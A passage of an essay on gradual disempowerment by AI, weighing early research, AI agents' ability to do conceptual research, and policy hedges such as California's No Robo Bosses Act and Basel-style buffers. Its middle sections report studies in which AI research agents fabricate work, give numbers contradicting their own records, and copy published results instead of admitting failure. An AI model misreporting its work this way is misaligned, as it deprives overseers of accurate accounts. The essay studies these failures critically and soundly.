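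| Speed of the drift | Years between clear signs and loss of bargaining power | If research starts when the signs are clear | If the groundwork is already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 12 | 6 years to spare | 9 years to spare |
| Twice as fast | 6 | Just in time | 3 years to spare |
| Three times as fast | 4 | 2 years late | 1 year to spare |
| Ten times as fast | 1.2 | 4.8 years late | 1.8 years late |

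When the drift is slow, waiting is safe, and researchers can study it directly instead of guessing. When it is extremely fast, even finished groundwork doesn't help unless governments have already acted on it. Early research makes the difference between success and failure in the middle of the table, where the drift takes a few years. A short timeline followed by a fairly slow takeoff would probably fall there.

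Waiting is the better choice if the drift is slow, its signs are clear, and institutions are still accountable to the public when those signs appear. It also makes sense for detailed remedies that depend on what AI turns out to be like, and for researchers who could do much more good by working to prevent a takeover. It is a poor choice for basic definitions, which people will need to recognise the signs, and for agreements that only work before anyone knows who will win.

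The table's most important assumption is that research stays slow. Short timelines also bring forward the date when AI can help with it. If AI could do the three years of research in a few weeks, starting late would be almost as good as having the groundwork ready, provided someone asked the right questions and the politics took no longer. The case for postponing therefore depends largely on whether AI systems can do this kind of conceptual research before the bargaining power is gone.

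## Can AI systems finish the conceptual work?

Even if AI could do years of research in weeks, somebody would still have to decide what it should study. For this reason, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that unfinished research agendas keep their value when timelines are short. He wrote about alignment theory, especially agent foundations and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), and didn't discuss structural risk.

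Suppose a theory would take people 30 years to finish, and AI able to do research arrives in three. Starting the theory now could still help, because people will have to choose what to give the AI researchers, and it is easiest to choose among lines of research that somebody has already made clear. Nesov thinks even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could serve as a prompt. Without one, people would have to rely more on AI's own judgement about what deserves attention. The argument works even for someone who thinks long timelines are very unlikely.

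A commenter made a similar point about research on ageing, much of which consists of collecting data on slow processes. The more years of data people have, the easier it will be for AI to take over the research. This applies to structural risk too, since an AI system in 2030 could not go back to 2026 to survey officials about how often they overruled AI systems.

Some structural risk researchers already expect to leave their hardest problem to AI. Douglas wants a formal theory of how to align a civilisation with its members, whom it also shapes. The theory might extend game theory to agents made up of smaller agents, and should explain, for example, why the United States Constitution doesn't lead to centralised power. His best guess is that people will have to wait for aligned early AGI to solve this, though he thinks it can't hurt to try in advance. He also worries that a solution could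 set off a scramble for power, and would prefer any scramble to happen while people still have a decent amount of influence.

### Who would set AI to work on it?

Nikola Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, pointed out that the AI workforce has to actually pursue the agenda. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect a line of research, their AI systems are unlikely to work on it, unless the systems see its value themselves and persuade the leaders. He concluded that researchers should focus on being credible and agreeing on how their work would do good.

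Structural risk research does badly on both counts, and its potential funders also have a conflict of interest. A company that pays for alignment theory gets better control of its product, but if it paid for a theory of structural risk, it might learn that its market power was part of the problem. A government might learn that its citizens need some way to cut off its revenue. Neither has much reason to assign thousands of AI researchers to the question.

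John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought company leaders would matter much less. He argued that no company has a lasting lead, and that outsiders can run their own research as long as one company sells a nearly up-to-date model. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies hold the computing power and would keep more of it for themselves if AI research became automated, so outsiders might finish too late to matter. Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit safety research at all. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models to the public, for instance because of their use in cyberattacks. If progress sped up, being 90 days behind could mean having a far weaker model.

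Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Such a limit wouldn't stop a historian from using the model to study tax revolts. Conceptual work also needs no training runs. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 of model use per project, which a university department, trade union or parliamentary committee could afford. Wentworth's answer therefore seems stronger for structural risk than for much technical work, at least while companies keep selling capable models.

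Whoever commissions the work can still influence the answer. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) separates three choices that people usually make for AI researchers: the area, the specific question, and which results to report. The developers of one well-known system, for example, submitted only its most promising complete papers for review. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* that subtle changes to a prompt could push agents to look for analyses that confirmed an expected result. A ministry that asked AI to show how its citizens remained influential might well get a convincing report even if they had lost their influence.

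Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, agreed with Nesov that some preparation is better than none, but guessed that short timelines still cut the value of such research by a factor of about ten. Deep theory also takes time away from policy and from safety work on existing systems. A flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas, so he suggested giving AI less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or verification. He suspected that theorists like the argument partly because it justifies what they already do.

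His factor of ten is a guess, but a toy calculation with invented numbers suggests how a loss of that size could arise. Suppose unfinished work has value only if AI can do this kind of research in time, someone with access commissions it, and people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If each condition has an independent 50% chance, the work keeps one eighth of its value. If researchers could raise the last two chances to 80% each, it would keep about a third.

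### One model, two very different results

The most direct evidence on whether AI can do the research comes from 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents tried to correct ten known faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of sticking to the truth). Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and received a score for how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method had closed. It could then read the other agents' results and try again.

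For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each and proposed ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because each human idea was tried once, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

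Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which seems to count against Nesov's argument. But every run began with a survey of existing research, and the agents mostly adopted the dominant method. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the same earlier approach. The agents relied on human work in both groups, and one more human idea made little difference. Structural risk research has no such body of tested methods, so an early agenda would probably have a larger effect there, whether good or bad.

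Kirgis and colleagues gave the same Claude model questions that came without a score. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for data tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, and the researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results on a six-point scale. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

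The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. The problems began when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways to build a detector, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The AI reviewers in the agents' own reviewing process never recommended acceptance, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. When the researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same problems recurred.

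Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. Some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose. Still, the way the agents failed is worrying for a preparadigmatic field, where much of the work is deciding whether an idea is wrong or was just tested badly.

### Do measurable targets explain the difference?

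Both studies used the same model, so a difference in basic ability can't explain the contrast. An obvious explanation is that Chen and colleagues gave their agents something to measure. But their agents also had an easier task, which was to improve a small model's score rather than write a paper good enough for a top conference.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Ten scientists, most of them connected to American national laboratories, proposed the follow-ups and set out what a successful paper on each had to establish. The agents received all these conditions in advance, along with the original paper, code and data, and had no time limit. Nine agents produced 135 papers, and none met every condition. Of the 135, 114 failed an honesty check, most often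 because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

Some of the 15 tasks had a clear quantity to improve, such as how quickly a method reconstructs an unknown function, and agents failed those too, so neither written criteria nor a measurable target was enough. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a separate evaluator also scored every attempt within hours, and the agents couldn't mark their own work. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study got plenty of feedback too, but they couldn't tell from a verdict of "weak reject" whether a small change was an improvement. Quick, independent and fine-grained feedback therefore explains the contrast better than measurability alone.

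The score of zero out of 135 may understate the agents' ability, because a paper failed if it missed a single condition, and an AI judge did the grading. Newer models also produce more honest papers. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the honesty check on 6 of 15 papers, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, passed on 11. If this trend continues, fabrication may soon be a minor problem, though a paper without fabrication can still fail to answer its research question.

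Some developers claim much better results. *ScientistTwo* (2026) presents a system whose papers supposedly meet the acceptance threshold of top AI conferences, but this calls for caution because the evaluation appears to rely at least partly on an automated reviewing tool. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 117 computer science papers by AI agents. When an AI reviewer saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers matched the average human submission to a leading conference. When reviewers also examined the underlying work, none of the 117 met the standard for acceptance. The models in that study are now several generations old, but reviews based only on the manuscript can still overrate a paper.

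Structural risk research offers AI hardly any of the feedback that helped Chen and colleagues' agents. Nobody can test a definition of lost influence for half an hour and get a score. An agent could test a tax rule in a simulated society, but the score would be only as good as the simulation, and somebody would first have to build that simulation on a theory of how people lose influence.

### Closer to home: economics and philosophy

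Trials in social science show a similar division between carrying out research and deciding what to do. Alizadeh and colleagues gave two coding agents the original data and code from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Claude Code reproduced 93.4% of 221 results, and OpenAI's Codex reproduced 62.1%. A small team studying structural risk could already use such agents to recheck the statistics behind dozens of historical case studies.

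The agents were less reliable when they had the expected answer. Without the published paper, both agents identified all ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. When Alizadeh and colleagues also supplied the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3%, because it tended to copy the reported number instead of noting that it couldn't reproduce it. An agent working on a historical case might make the same mistake if it has already seen the conclusion of the field's best-known paper.

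*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 economics papers written entirely by AI with 41 human papers from two leading journals. An AI judge preferred the human paper in 82.9% of direct comparisons. Li attributes about 71% of the quality gap to the ideas and the rest to their execution. About three quarters of the AI papers, but only a quarter of the human ones, used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change when a policy affects only one of them. In execution, the AI papers were weakest at explaining the mechanism behind an effect and about as good as the human papers at checking whether a result was robust.

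That profile suits structural risk research poorly, because the field needs an agreed mechanism more than another robustness check. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the human papers had already been selected by top journals, the AI system was built to look for policy changes that suit its main method, and other language models did all the judging. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) also cites evidence that research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do, so running more copies may do little to widen a field's range of ideas.

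Trials in philosophy are rarer, and the most relevant one tests whether AI can judge arguments, not whether it can produce a theory. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety. The paper calls a question conceptual if it has no accessible correct answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Much of structural risk research fits that description. Human experts rated how central, strong, correct and clear each critique was, and the paper compares AI ratings with the experts' ratings.

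One text in the dataset claims to derive a moral duty from facts alone. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that he therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts gave this critique almost no credit, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 rated the critique's strength at 0.9 out of 1. More capable models generally did better on the dataset, so current ones have probably improved, but longer reasoning usually didn't help. An AI judge that missed this kind of distinction could easily miss that Davidson and Kulveit meant different things by "aligned".

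### How would anyone check the answer?

One commenter dismissed Nesov's argument, saying that the AI people hoped to rely on would itself be misaligned. The plan could fail even without misalignment. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that AI systems doing research honestly could still produce convincing but badly wrong results. They are most concerned about tasks, such as deciding which lines of research to pursue, that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

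Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too, but AI's mistakes may be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI can also produce far more work than people can read, and copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. If ten AI studies of ten countries all concluded that citizens have kept their influence, but all used the same poor definition of influence, their agreement would look like strong evidence while adding little to what a single study showed.

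Most sciences survive errors like this because later work exposes them. Physicists believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't count on such correction, because a mistake could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices. Structural risk researchers have more time to correct their errors if the drift is slow, but not after lock-in. A government that wrongly believed its safeguards were working might discover the mistake only when citizens tried to use them.

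Bowkis and colleagues suggest some ways to test the checkers. One team could have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Researchers could also see whether agents can correctly solve a problem that people solved after the model's training data ended. To address the conflict of interest in structural risk research, a trade union and an employers' association could also put the same question to AI models from different companies. If both got the same answer, it would be hard to attribute it to the commissioner's wishes or one model's blind spots. If they got different answers, reviewers could examine the point where the two analyses diverge.

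### What to hand over

To hand off this work usefully, researchers need to give AI systems more than a reading list and a request to solve gradual disempowerment. The instructions that Lee and colleagues gave their agents are a good starting point. They stated the question, what had to stay fixed, what the agents could change, and what would count as success, and they required each claim to be traceable to a record. The agents still failed, but the instructions made it possible to see how.

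The table applies this to the problem of defining a loss of citizens' influence. The example is invented, though it draws on disputes from 2025 and 2026, and it is not an agreed specification.

| Part of the handoff | Example | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit question | How much less can ordinary citizens change what their government does than they could in a given year? | The agent answers an easier question |
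| Rejected approaches | Average influence, because it can hide a ruling class; whether the majority gets its way, because constitutional rights would count as a loss | The agent repeats a known failure |
| Test cases | A country where half the citizens have all the influence, and one where everybody's influence has halved; a king in whose name officials govern | The definition fits only the story that inspired it |
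| Criteria of success | Critics and defenders of the founding paper both accept the verdicts on cases the agent hasn't seen, and a statistical office could collect the data | The agent writes a persuasive paper that settles nothing |

The list of rejected approaches should record why researchers gave up on each idea and how hard they tried. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study discarded promising hypotheses after weak tests, and a bare list of failures would encourage agents to do this more. A good record can also save effort. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though this was a single run.

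Researchers should keep some test cases secret, as Chen and colleagues did, so that an agent can't shape its definition to fit them. They should also let the agent report that the question makes no sense or that it found no answer. Kirgis and colleagues required their agents to write a paper whatever happened, and they think this may have pushed one agent towards its sweeping negative conclusion.

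Test cases and records of failure also partly address Charbel-Raphaël's worry about flawed agendas. If researchers hand over a mistaken theory, AI may waste effort elaborating it. A case that any sound definition must get right stays useful whichever theory turns out to be correct. Researchers preparing a handoff should therefore put more work into cases and criteria than into their favourite explanation, and they can start well before they agree on one. Much of the raw material is already in the comments that Davidson, Kulveit, Greenblatt and others exchanged in 2025, and a careful editor could probably assemble a first version within weeks.

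## Which policies make sense before the threat is well defined?

Governments, like researchers, can prepare for a threat before anyone agrees on how to define it. They can adopt policy hedges, which are measures that limit the damage or keep later choices open while the threat is still poorly understood. A bad law can last for decades, far longer than the afternoon a researcher might lose to a bad test case, so a hedge needs a better justification than the chance that it might help.

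### The value of keeping choices open

Economists first worked out the case for hedging in debates about forests and rivers. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced what economists now call quasi-option value. Because a government can't restore a forest it has cleared, it can only keep the choice open by leaving the forest standing. If it will soon learn more about what the forest is worth, being able to decide later has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

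The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a government deciding whether to clear a forest that may hold valuable genetic information. If the government leaves the forest standing for now and then preserves it for good, it gets 320 if the information is there and 60 if it isn't. If it leaves the forest for now and clears it later, it gets 140 either way. Suppose, to simplify the example, that the odds are even and that clearing the forest at once is worth 200. Committing now to preserve the forest is worth 190 on average, so the ordinary comparison favours clearing it. But a government that waits can preserve the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't, which is worth 230 on average. The quasi-option value is the 30 gained over clearing at once.

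This result holds even if the decision-maker doesn't dislike risk. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the option to postpone is valuable only if she will learn something by waiting.

A government that puts off regulating AI may not be keeping its options open the way it would by leaving the forest standing, because companies and ministries keep replacing people while it waits. It may be closer to a government that lets the loggers in while it decides. The OECD notes the same complication for climate change, where it may be impossible to recover money spent on prevention or to reverse warming caused by delay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) frames the question for policymakers as whether the evidence will arrive before the risks or benefits are locked in, and whether anyone can make it arrive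 sooner.

The argument also does not support stopping AI until everything is clear. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. But some information about AI arrives only when people use it. A country that kept AI out of every office would learn little about how offices that rely on AI treat their staff. Option value therefore supports limited uses of AI that people can stop, and it counts most heavily against uses that would be hard to undo.

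The original argument for caution is also clearest for all-or-nothing choices, such as clearing a forest, whereas most rules about AI can be made stricter or looser. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

There is little evidence on how much option value should change policy. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than conventional factors, such as the forests' value to the rest of the world. Anyone who wants to hedge against gradual disempowerment still has to ask how likely it is, how bad it would be and whether the hedge would work.

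### When a hedge pays

An example with invented numbers shows how these questions are related. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a threat is real, and that a real threat would cause a loss of 20 if nobody stopped it. A government that waits until the threat is clear has a 50% chance of stopping it. A hedge that costs 1 today would raise that chance to 90%.

Without the hedge, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2. With it, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.4. The hedge costs the government 1 and reduces the expected loss by 1.6, so it is worth buying even though the threat is probably not real.

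The gain is the chance that the threat is real, times its cost, times the chance that the hedge addresses the right problem, times the improvement in the success rate. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time. In the row with a review, the government spends a quarter of the money, finds out whether the hedge addresses the right problem, and cancels it if it doesn't.

| Case | Late response succeeds without hedge | With a well-aimed hedge | Expected gain | Expected cost | Better choice |
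|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 50% | 90% | 1.6 | 1 | Hedge |
| Even chance that it addresses the wrong problem | 50% | 90% | 0.8 | 1 | Wait |
| The same, with an early review | 50% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.63 | Hedge |
| Long timelines | 80% | 90% | 0.4 | 1 | Wait |
| Very short timelines | 10% | 30% | 0.8 | 1 | Wait |

Hedging looks most useful when timelines are of intermediate length, much as early research did. When timelines are long, a late response usually works anyway, so hedging adds little, and when they are very short, the response usually fails even with hedging.

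This reasoning doesn't require knowing the exact probability of the threat. If the other numbers in the basic example stay fixed, the hedge is worthwhile when the threat has more than a 12.5% chance of being real. Similarly, if only the chance that the hedge addresses the right problem varies, the hedge is worthwhile when that chance is above 62.5%. Better concepts can raise that chance, and so turn a bad policy into a good one, even if nobody changes their estimate of how likely the threat is.

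The example assumes that a badly aimed hedge only wastes money, but some would do more harm than that. Douglas's nationalised laboratory, for instance, might lead to a coup, and a gain of 0.8 wouldn't make up for one.

This suggests four questions to ask of any real proposal. Would it help whether a few people end up with the power, as Davidson expects, or everyone gradually loses control of institutions, as Kulveit fears? Can a government correct the policy if it turns out to be wrong? What does it cost? Can it take effect in time?

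### Keeping a person in the decision

California's No Robo Bosses Act, enacted on 30 September 2026, is a good test case. Legislators wanted to protect workers, not to prevent gradual disempowerment, but the law requires human oversight of some decisions that employers might otherwise leave to AI. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, described it before the signing as the first such law in the United States.

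From July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, it must have a person corroborate the decision, for example by checking personnel files or interviewing witnesses, according to GovBuddy's text of *SB 947* (2026). If that person can't corroborate the system's output, or finds it misleading, the employer can't use it. The employee gets a written notice and can ask for a description of the data the system used about them. The law covers cities, school districts and state government as well as companies.

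The governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a broader bill the year before. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that he called it "overly broad" and wanted to wait to see how well forthcoming privacy regulations worked before enacting anything new. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that the vetoed bill would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and would have protected independent contractors too. The new law burdens employers less, but it leaves many more decisions to machines.

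The law does little directly to hedge against gradual disempowerment. It limits how an employer can use AI to judge a worker, but doesn't stop the employer from giving her job to AI. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a decision, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the system.

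The law's value as a hedge comes more from the human expertise it preserves. Employers will still need staff who can explain a dismissal, and judges will gain experience in deciding whether a human review was genuine. A later legislature could extend the same rule to welfare payments or business licences more easily than it could create one after officials had forgotten how to make those decisions themselves.

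Newsom signed another bill that may be the better hedge. From January 2027, employers that already have to give notice of a mass layoff will also have to say whether AI or other automation wholly or substantially caused it. They must list how many people are affected, their occupations and the work that machines will take over. The state will publish summaries. The rule doesn't protect any jobs, but it should produce information that helps people choose later policies, and option value depends on that kind of learning.

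Douglas expects red tape against gradual disempowerment to fail in the long run but thinks it is crucial in the short run. If AI can assess a case in seconds and a person needs an hour, a rule requiring the person costs more as AI improves, and the pressure grows to repeal the rule or turn it into a formality. In the meantime, the rule keeps people in positions from which they can bargain for more durable protections.

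He adds that this depends on finding barriers that are legible, useful and feasible. California's law shows how hard it is to make a barrier both legible and useful. Whether an employer relied "solely" on a machine is fairly easy to check, but a company can avoid that rule by having a manager click "approve". The rule about relying "primarily" on a machine is meant to cover such cases. But as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out, the law never defines "primarily relies", so the courts will probably have to.

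The law came quickly for legislation but slowly relative to the shortest AI forecasts. The legislature passed the first version in September 2025, and the second takes effect almost 22 months later, in 2027. Lifland and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher that year.

### Taxing AI without freeing the state from its citizens

The founding paper on gradual disempowerment suggests taxing revenue from AI to give people an income and subsidise human work in important sectors. This would help if the main danger were that people couldn't afford to live.

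But if the revenue went into the general budget, a successful tax could create what the same paper warns about, a state that no longer depends on its citizens. Ministers might worry more about a handful of AI companies than about millions of voters. Davidson's investment accounts would be safer, but a government that saw the problem only as poverty would probably choose the general budget because it is more flexible.

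Tax rates are easy to change in principle, though ministries that depend on the revenue will resist a cut. A low tax on AI revenue might be a sensible way to start. Officials would have to define AI revenue and build a system for collecting the tax, and a later government could then raise the rate quickly if wages collapsed. The economic cost would be small at first, although companies might move their profits abroad to avoid even a low rate.

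Greenblatt thinks redistribution is good but less worth working on now than some other measures. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series on what happens when powerful institutions no longer need people's work, goes further and argues that institutional solutions alone won't be stable. It warns that people could lose their economic value before governments finish designing the institutions meant to protect them. It therefore recommends spreading technology that keeps people economically useful for as long as possible.

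### Greenblatt's list

Greenblatt wrote his list of remedies for the "intelligence curse" in about an hour and a half. He doubts the problem would disempower everyone, but thinks power could well become concentrated in a smaller group. He offers the list to people who worry about the problem more than he does.

Greenblatt's first proposal, which he calls mandatory interoperability, would give outside companies deep enough access to AI developers' models to customise them. Secure third parties could hold copies of the models and provide this access. He compares this to rules that make a telephone company open its network to rivals. AI developers could still earn about as much as before, so they might oppose this less than publishing their models. Regulators would need a separate safeguard against uses such as making biological weapons.

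A commenter objected that AI companies get their power from their profits and from having better models than the public, and that the right to customise a model changes neither. Someone replied that competition among the outside firms could reduce those profits if access were cheap enough. That seems right, but the proposal then depends on a regulator that can set a fair price, which is harder than checking that access exists.

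The second proposal is to give every person an AI representative to advise her and act for her. It could invest her money as well as a large fund would, or warn her that shareholders were losing control of a company. Greenblatt thinks this would resolve most of the problem if people got these representatives while they still had power. The founding paper also suggests AI delegates, so people who disagree about the threat can agree on at least the outline of this remedy.

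The objections are serious. One commenter argued that until AI is good enough to make human skill irrelevant, a large company's lawyers will get more out of it than an ordinary worker can, and that by then the worker will have lost her bargaining power. He also asked who would run the system. A government could make the seemingly reasonable demand that every representative obey the law before its user, and then rewrite the law. A representative also can't bargain well for somebody who has nothing that others need.

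Another commenter asked what would happen if a citizen had one modest AI system and the government ran tens of thousands of better ones. He expected the citizen's AI representative to end up agreeing with whatever the government wanted.

A reply pointed out that the powerful aren't a single group. Politicians, companies and courts want different things, and some of them would have reasons to side with citizens. This weakens the claim that any public system would quickly come under hostile control, but it doesn't help workers who have nothing to offer. AI representatives therefore seem better suited to supplementing votes and property than to replacing them. An easy early step would be to make companies disclose whose instructions an AI adviser puts first.

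Finally, Greenblatt recommends improving public awareness through transparency, demonstrations of what AI can do, and frequent model releases. Frequent releases would also narrow the gap between the systems citizens use and those companies keep for themselves. He thinks takeoff may be too fast for awareness to help much, but notes that people who worry about gradual disempowerment usually expect a slower takeoff.

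Greenblatt gives low priority to the main remedy in the "intelligence curse" essays, making people working with AI more competitive, because businesses already have enormous incentives to do that and speeding up the economy might also speed up AI. An essay co-author replied that the race to build AI that replaces people is driven much more by the beliefs of a few companies than Greenblatt assumes. If so, a different vision could still redirect it. Another commenter doubted this because he thought replacing people accounts for nearly all of AI's commercial value. Neither side had much evidence, so a government would be unwise to stake a large budget on either view.

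The table compares the main proposals. The entries are rough judgements, and a different design could change most of them.

| Proposal | If power concentrates | If institutions drift from everyone | Ease of correction | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of dismissals | Helps a little | Helps a little, if the review is genuine | Easy | Low now, rising as AI improves | About two years in California |
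| Public notices of layoffs due to AI | Helps people see it | Helps people see it | Easy | Low | Months, once enacted |
| AI tax paid into the state budget | May make it worse | May make it worse | Harder once ministries depend on it | Moderate | Years |
| AI tax paid into citizens' own accounts | Helps | Helps people keep an income, less clearly their influence | Moderate | Moderate | Years, and longer for savings to build up |
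| AI representatives | Helps only if rulers don't control them | Helps if they are loyal and good enough | Easy for users, hard if one system serves everybody | High | Depends on the technology |
| Mandatory interoperability | Helps somewhat | Helps if AI that serves people badly is part of the cause | Moderate | Moderate, with security risks | Years |

The notices look worthwhile because they cost little and don't depend on which theory is right, but they change nothing unless somebody acts on them. The tax has the widest range of possible outcomes, so researchers could do a lot of good by working out how to design it. None of these measures would be enough on its own if gradual disempowerment is real.

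### The banks that held more capital

Governments have hedged against a poorly understood structural risk before. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, regulators wanted to protect against systemic risk, the danger that trouble at some banks brings down the whole system, but they didn't agree on how to measure it. As late as 2012, *A Survey of Systemic Risk Analytics*, by Bisias, Flood and colleagues, described 31 measures.

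Regulators from the main financial centres went ahead anyway and agreed in 2010 on the rules known as Basel III, which require banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses first. The minimum rose to 4.5% of assets, weighted by risk. The rules added a 2.5% buffer that banks could run down in bad times, subject to limits on dividends and bonuses. National regulators could add up to another 2.5% when lending grew dangerously fast, and remove it in a downturn.

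The fixed buffer is a good example of robustness because a bank can use its capital to absorb losses from bad mortgages, a foreign crisis or something nobody has thought of. The adjustable buffer required regulators to judge whether danger was building up. The rules included a guide that compared a country's total credit with its long-term trend, but economists disputed how well it worked, and regulators didn't have to follow it mechanically.

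When the COVID-19 pandemic shut down economies in March 2020, large banks had much more capital than before 2008, and they mostly kept lending. Britain and Sweden cut their adjustable capital buffers to zero to help banks keep lending. Many other countries, including the United States, had nothing to cut because they had never raised theirs. More regulators have since decided to keep the buffer above zero in ordinary times, so that they don't have to recognise the danger before preparing for it.

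It wasn't a clean test, because governments and central banks also gave households, companies and markets massive support. Then in March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank collapsed within days after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. It had reported more capital than required, but the rules that applied to it let it leave out large losses on its bonds. Credit Suisse also met its capital requirements shortly before the Swiss authorities arranged its sale. Capital buffers protect well against losses but less well against a sudden loss of confidence.

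The banking precedent supports acting before the theory is settled, but the regulators had advantages that structural risk researchers lack. They had just been through what everyone recognised as a crisis, and they could measure a bank's capital even if nobody could agree on how much systemic risk the bank created. Even with these advantages, they gave banks until 2019, nine years after the agreement, to meet the rules in full.

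The closest equivalent of bank capital would be something that helps citizens resist a loss of influence, however it happens. Personal savings, independent courts and the right to organise are plausible candidates. As the regulators found with the adjustable buffer, having such protections in place beforehand is safer than relying on noticing when to add them.

### Too early to know, too late to change

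The standard objection to early regulation is a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, society has built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the early twentieth century, which worried most about the dust that cars threw up from unsurfaced roads.

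A legislature that regulates gradual disempowerment today may well be addressing the wrong problem. In the toy example, an even chance of doing so was enough to make the hedge not worthwhile. Short timelines make the dilemma worse because they leave less time between learning what is wrong and losing the chance to fix it.

Collingridge still recommended acting, but through decisions that are easy to correct and do little harm if they turn out to be wrong. A rule about dust would have met that standard, since surfaced roads were useful anyway. California's law also meets it fairly well, because the legislature can amend it next year.

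Making policies easy to correct has a drawback when the danger is a loss of political power. If citizens can easily repeal a protective law, so can the people who would profit from its repeal, and they may be in a better position to do it later. An expiry date is especially risky. If a law protecting human review lapses after five years unless parliament renews it, and citizens have lost influence by then, its opponents only have to wait. A compulsory public review after two years, with the law staying in force unless parliament votes to change it, would allow correction without making repeal the default. Only arrangements that would help under many accounts of the threat, such as independent courts, deserve stronger protection.

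### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, object to basing any policy on speculative risks. They call a risk speculative if it might turn out to be zero once people know more. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. They also argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from.

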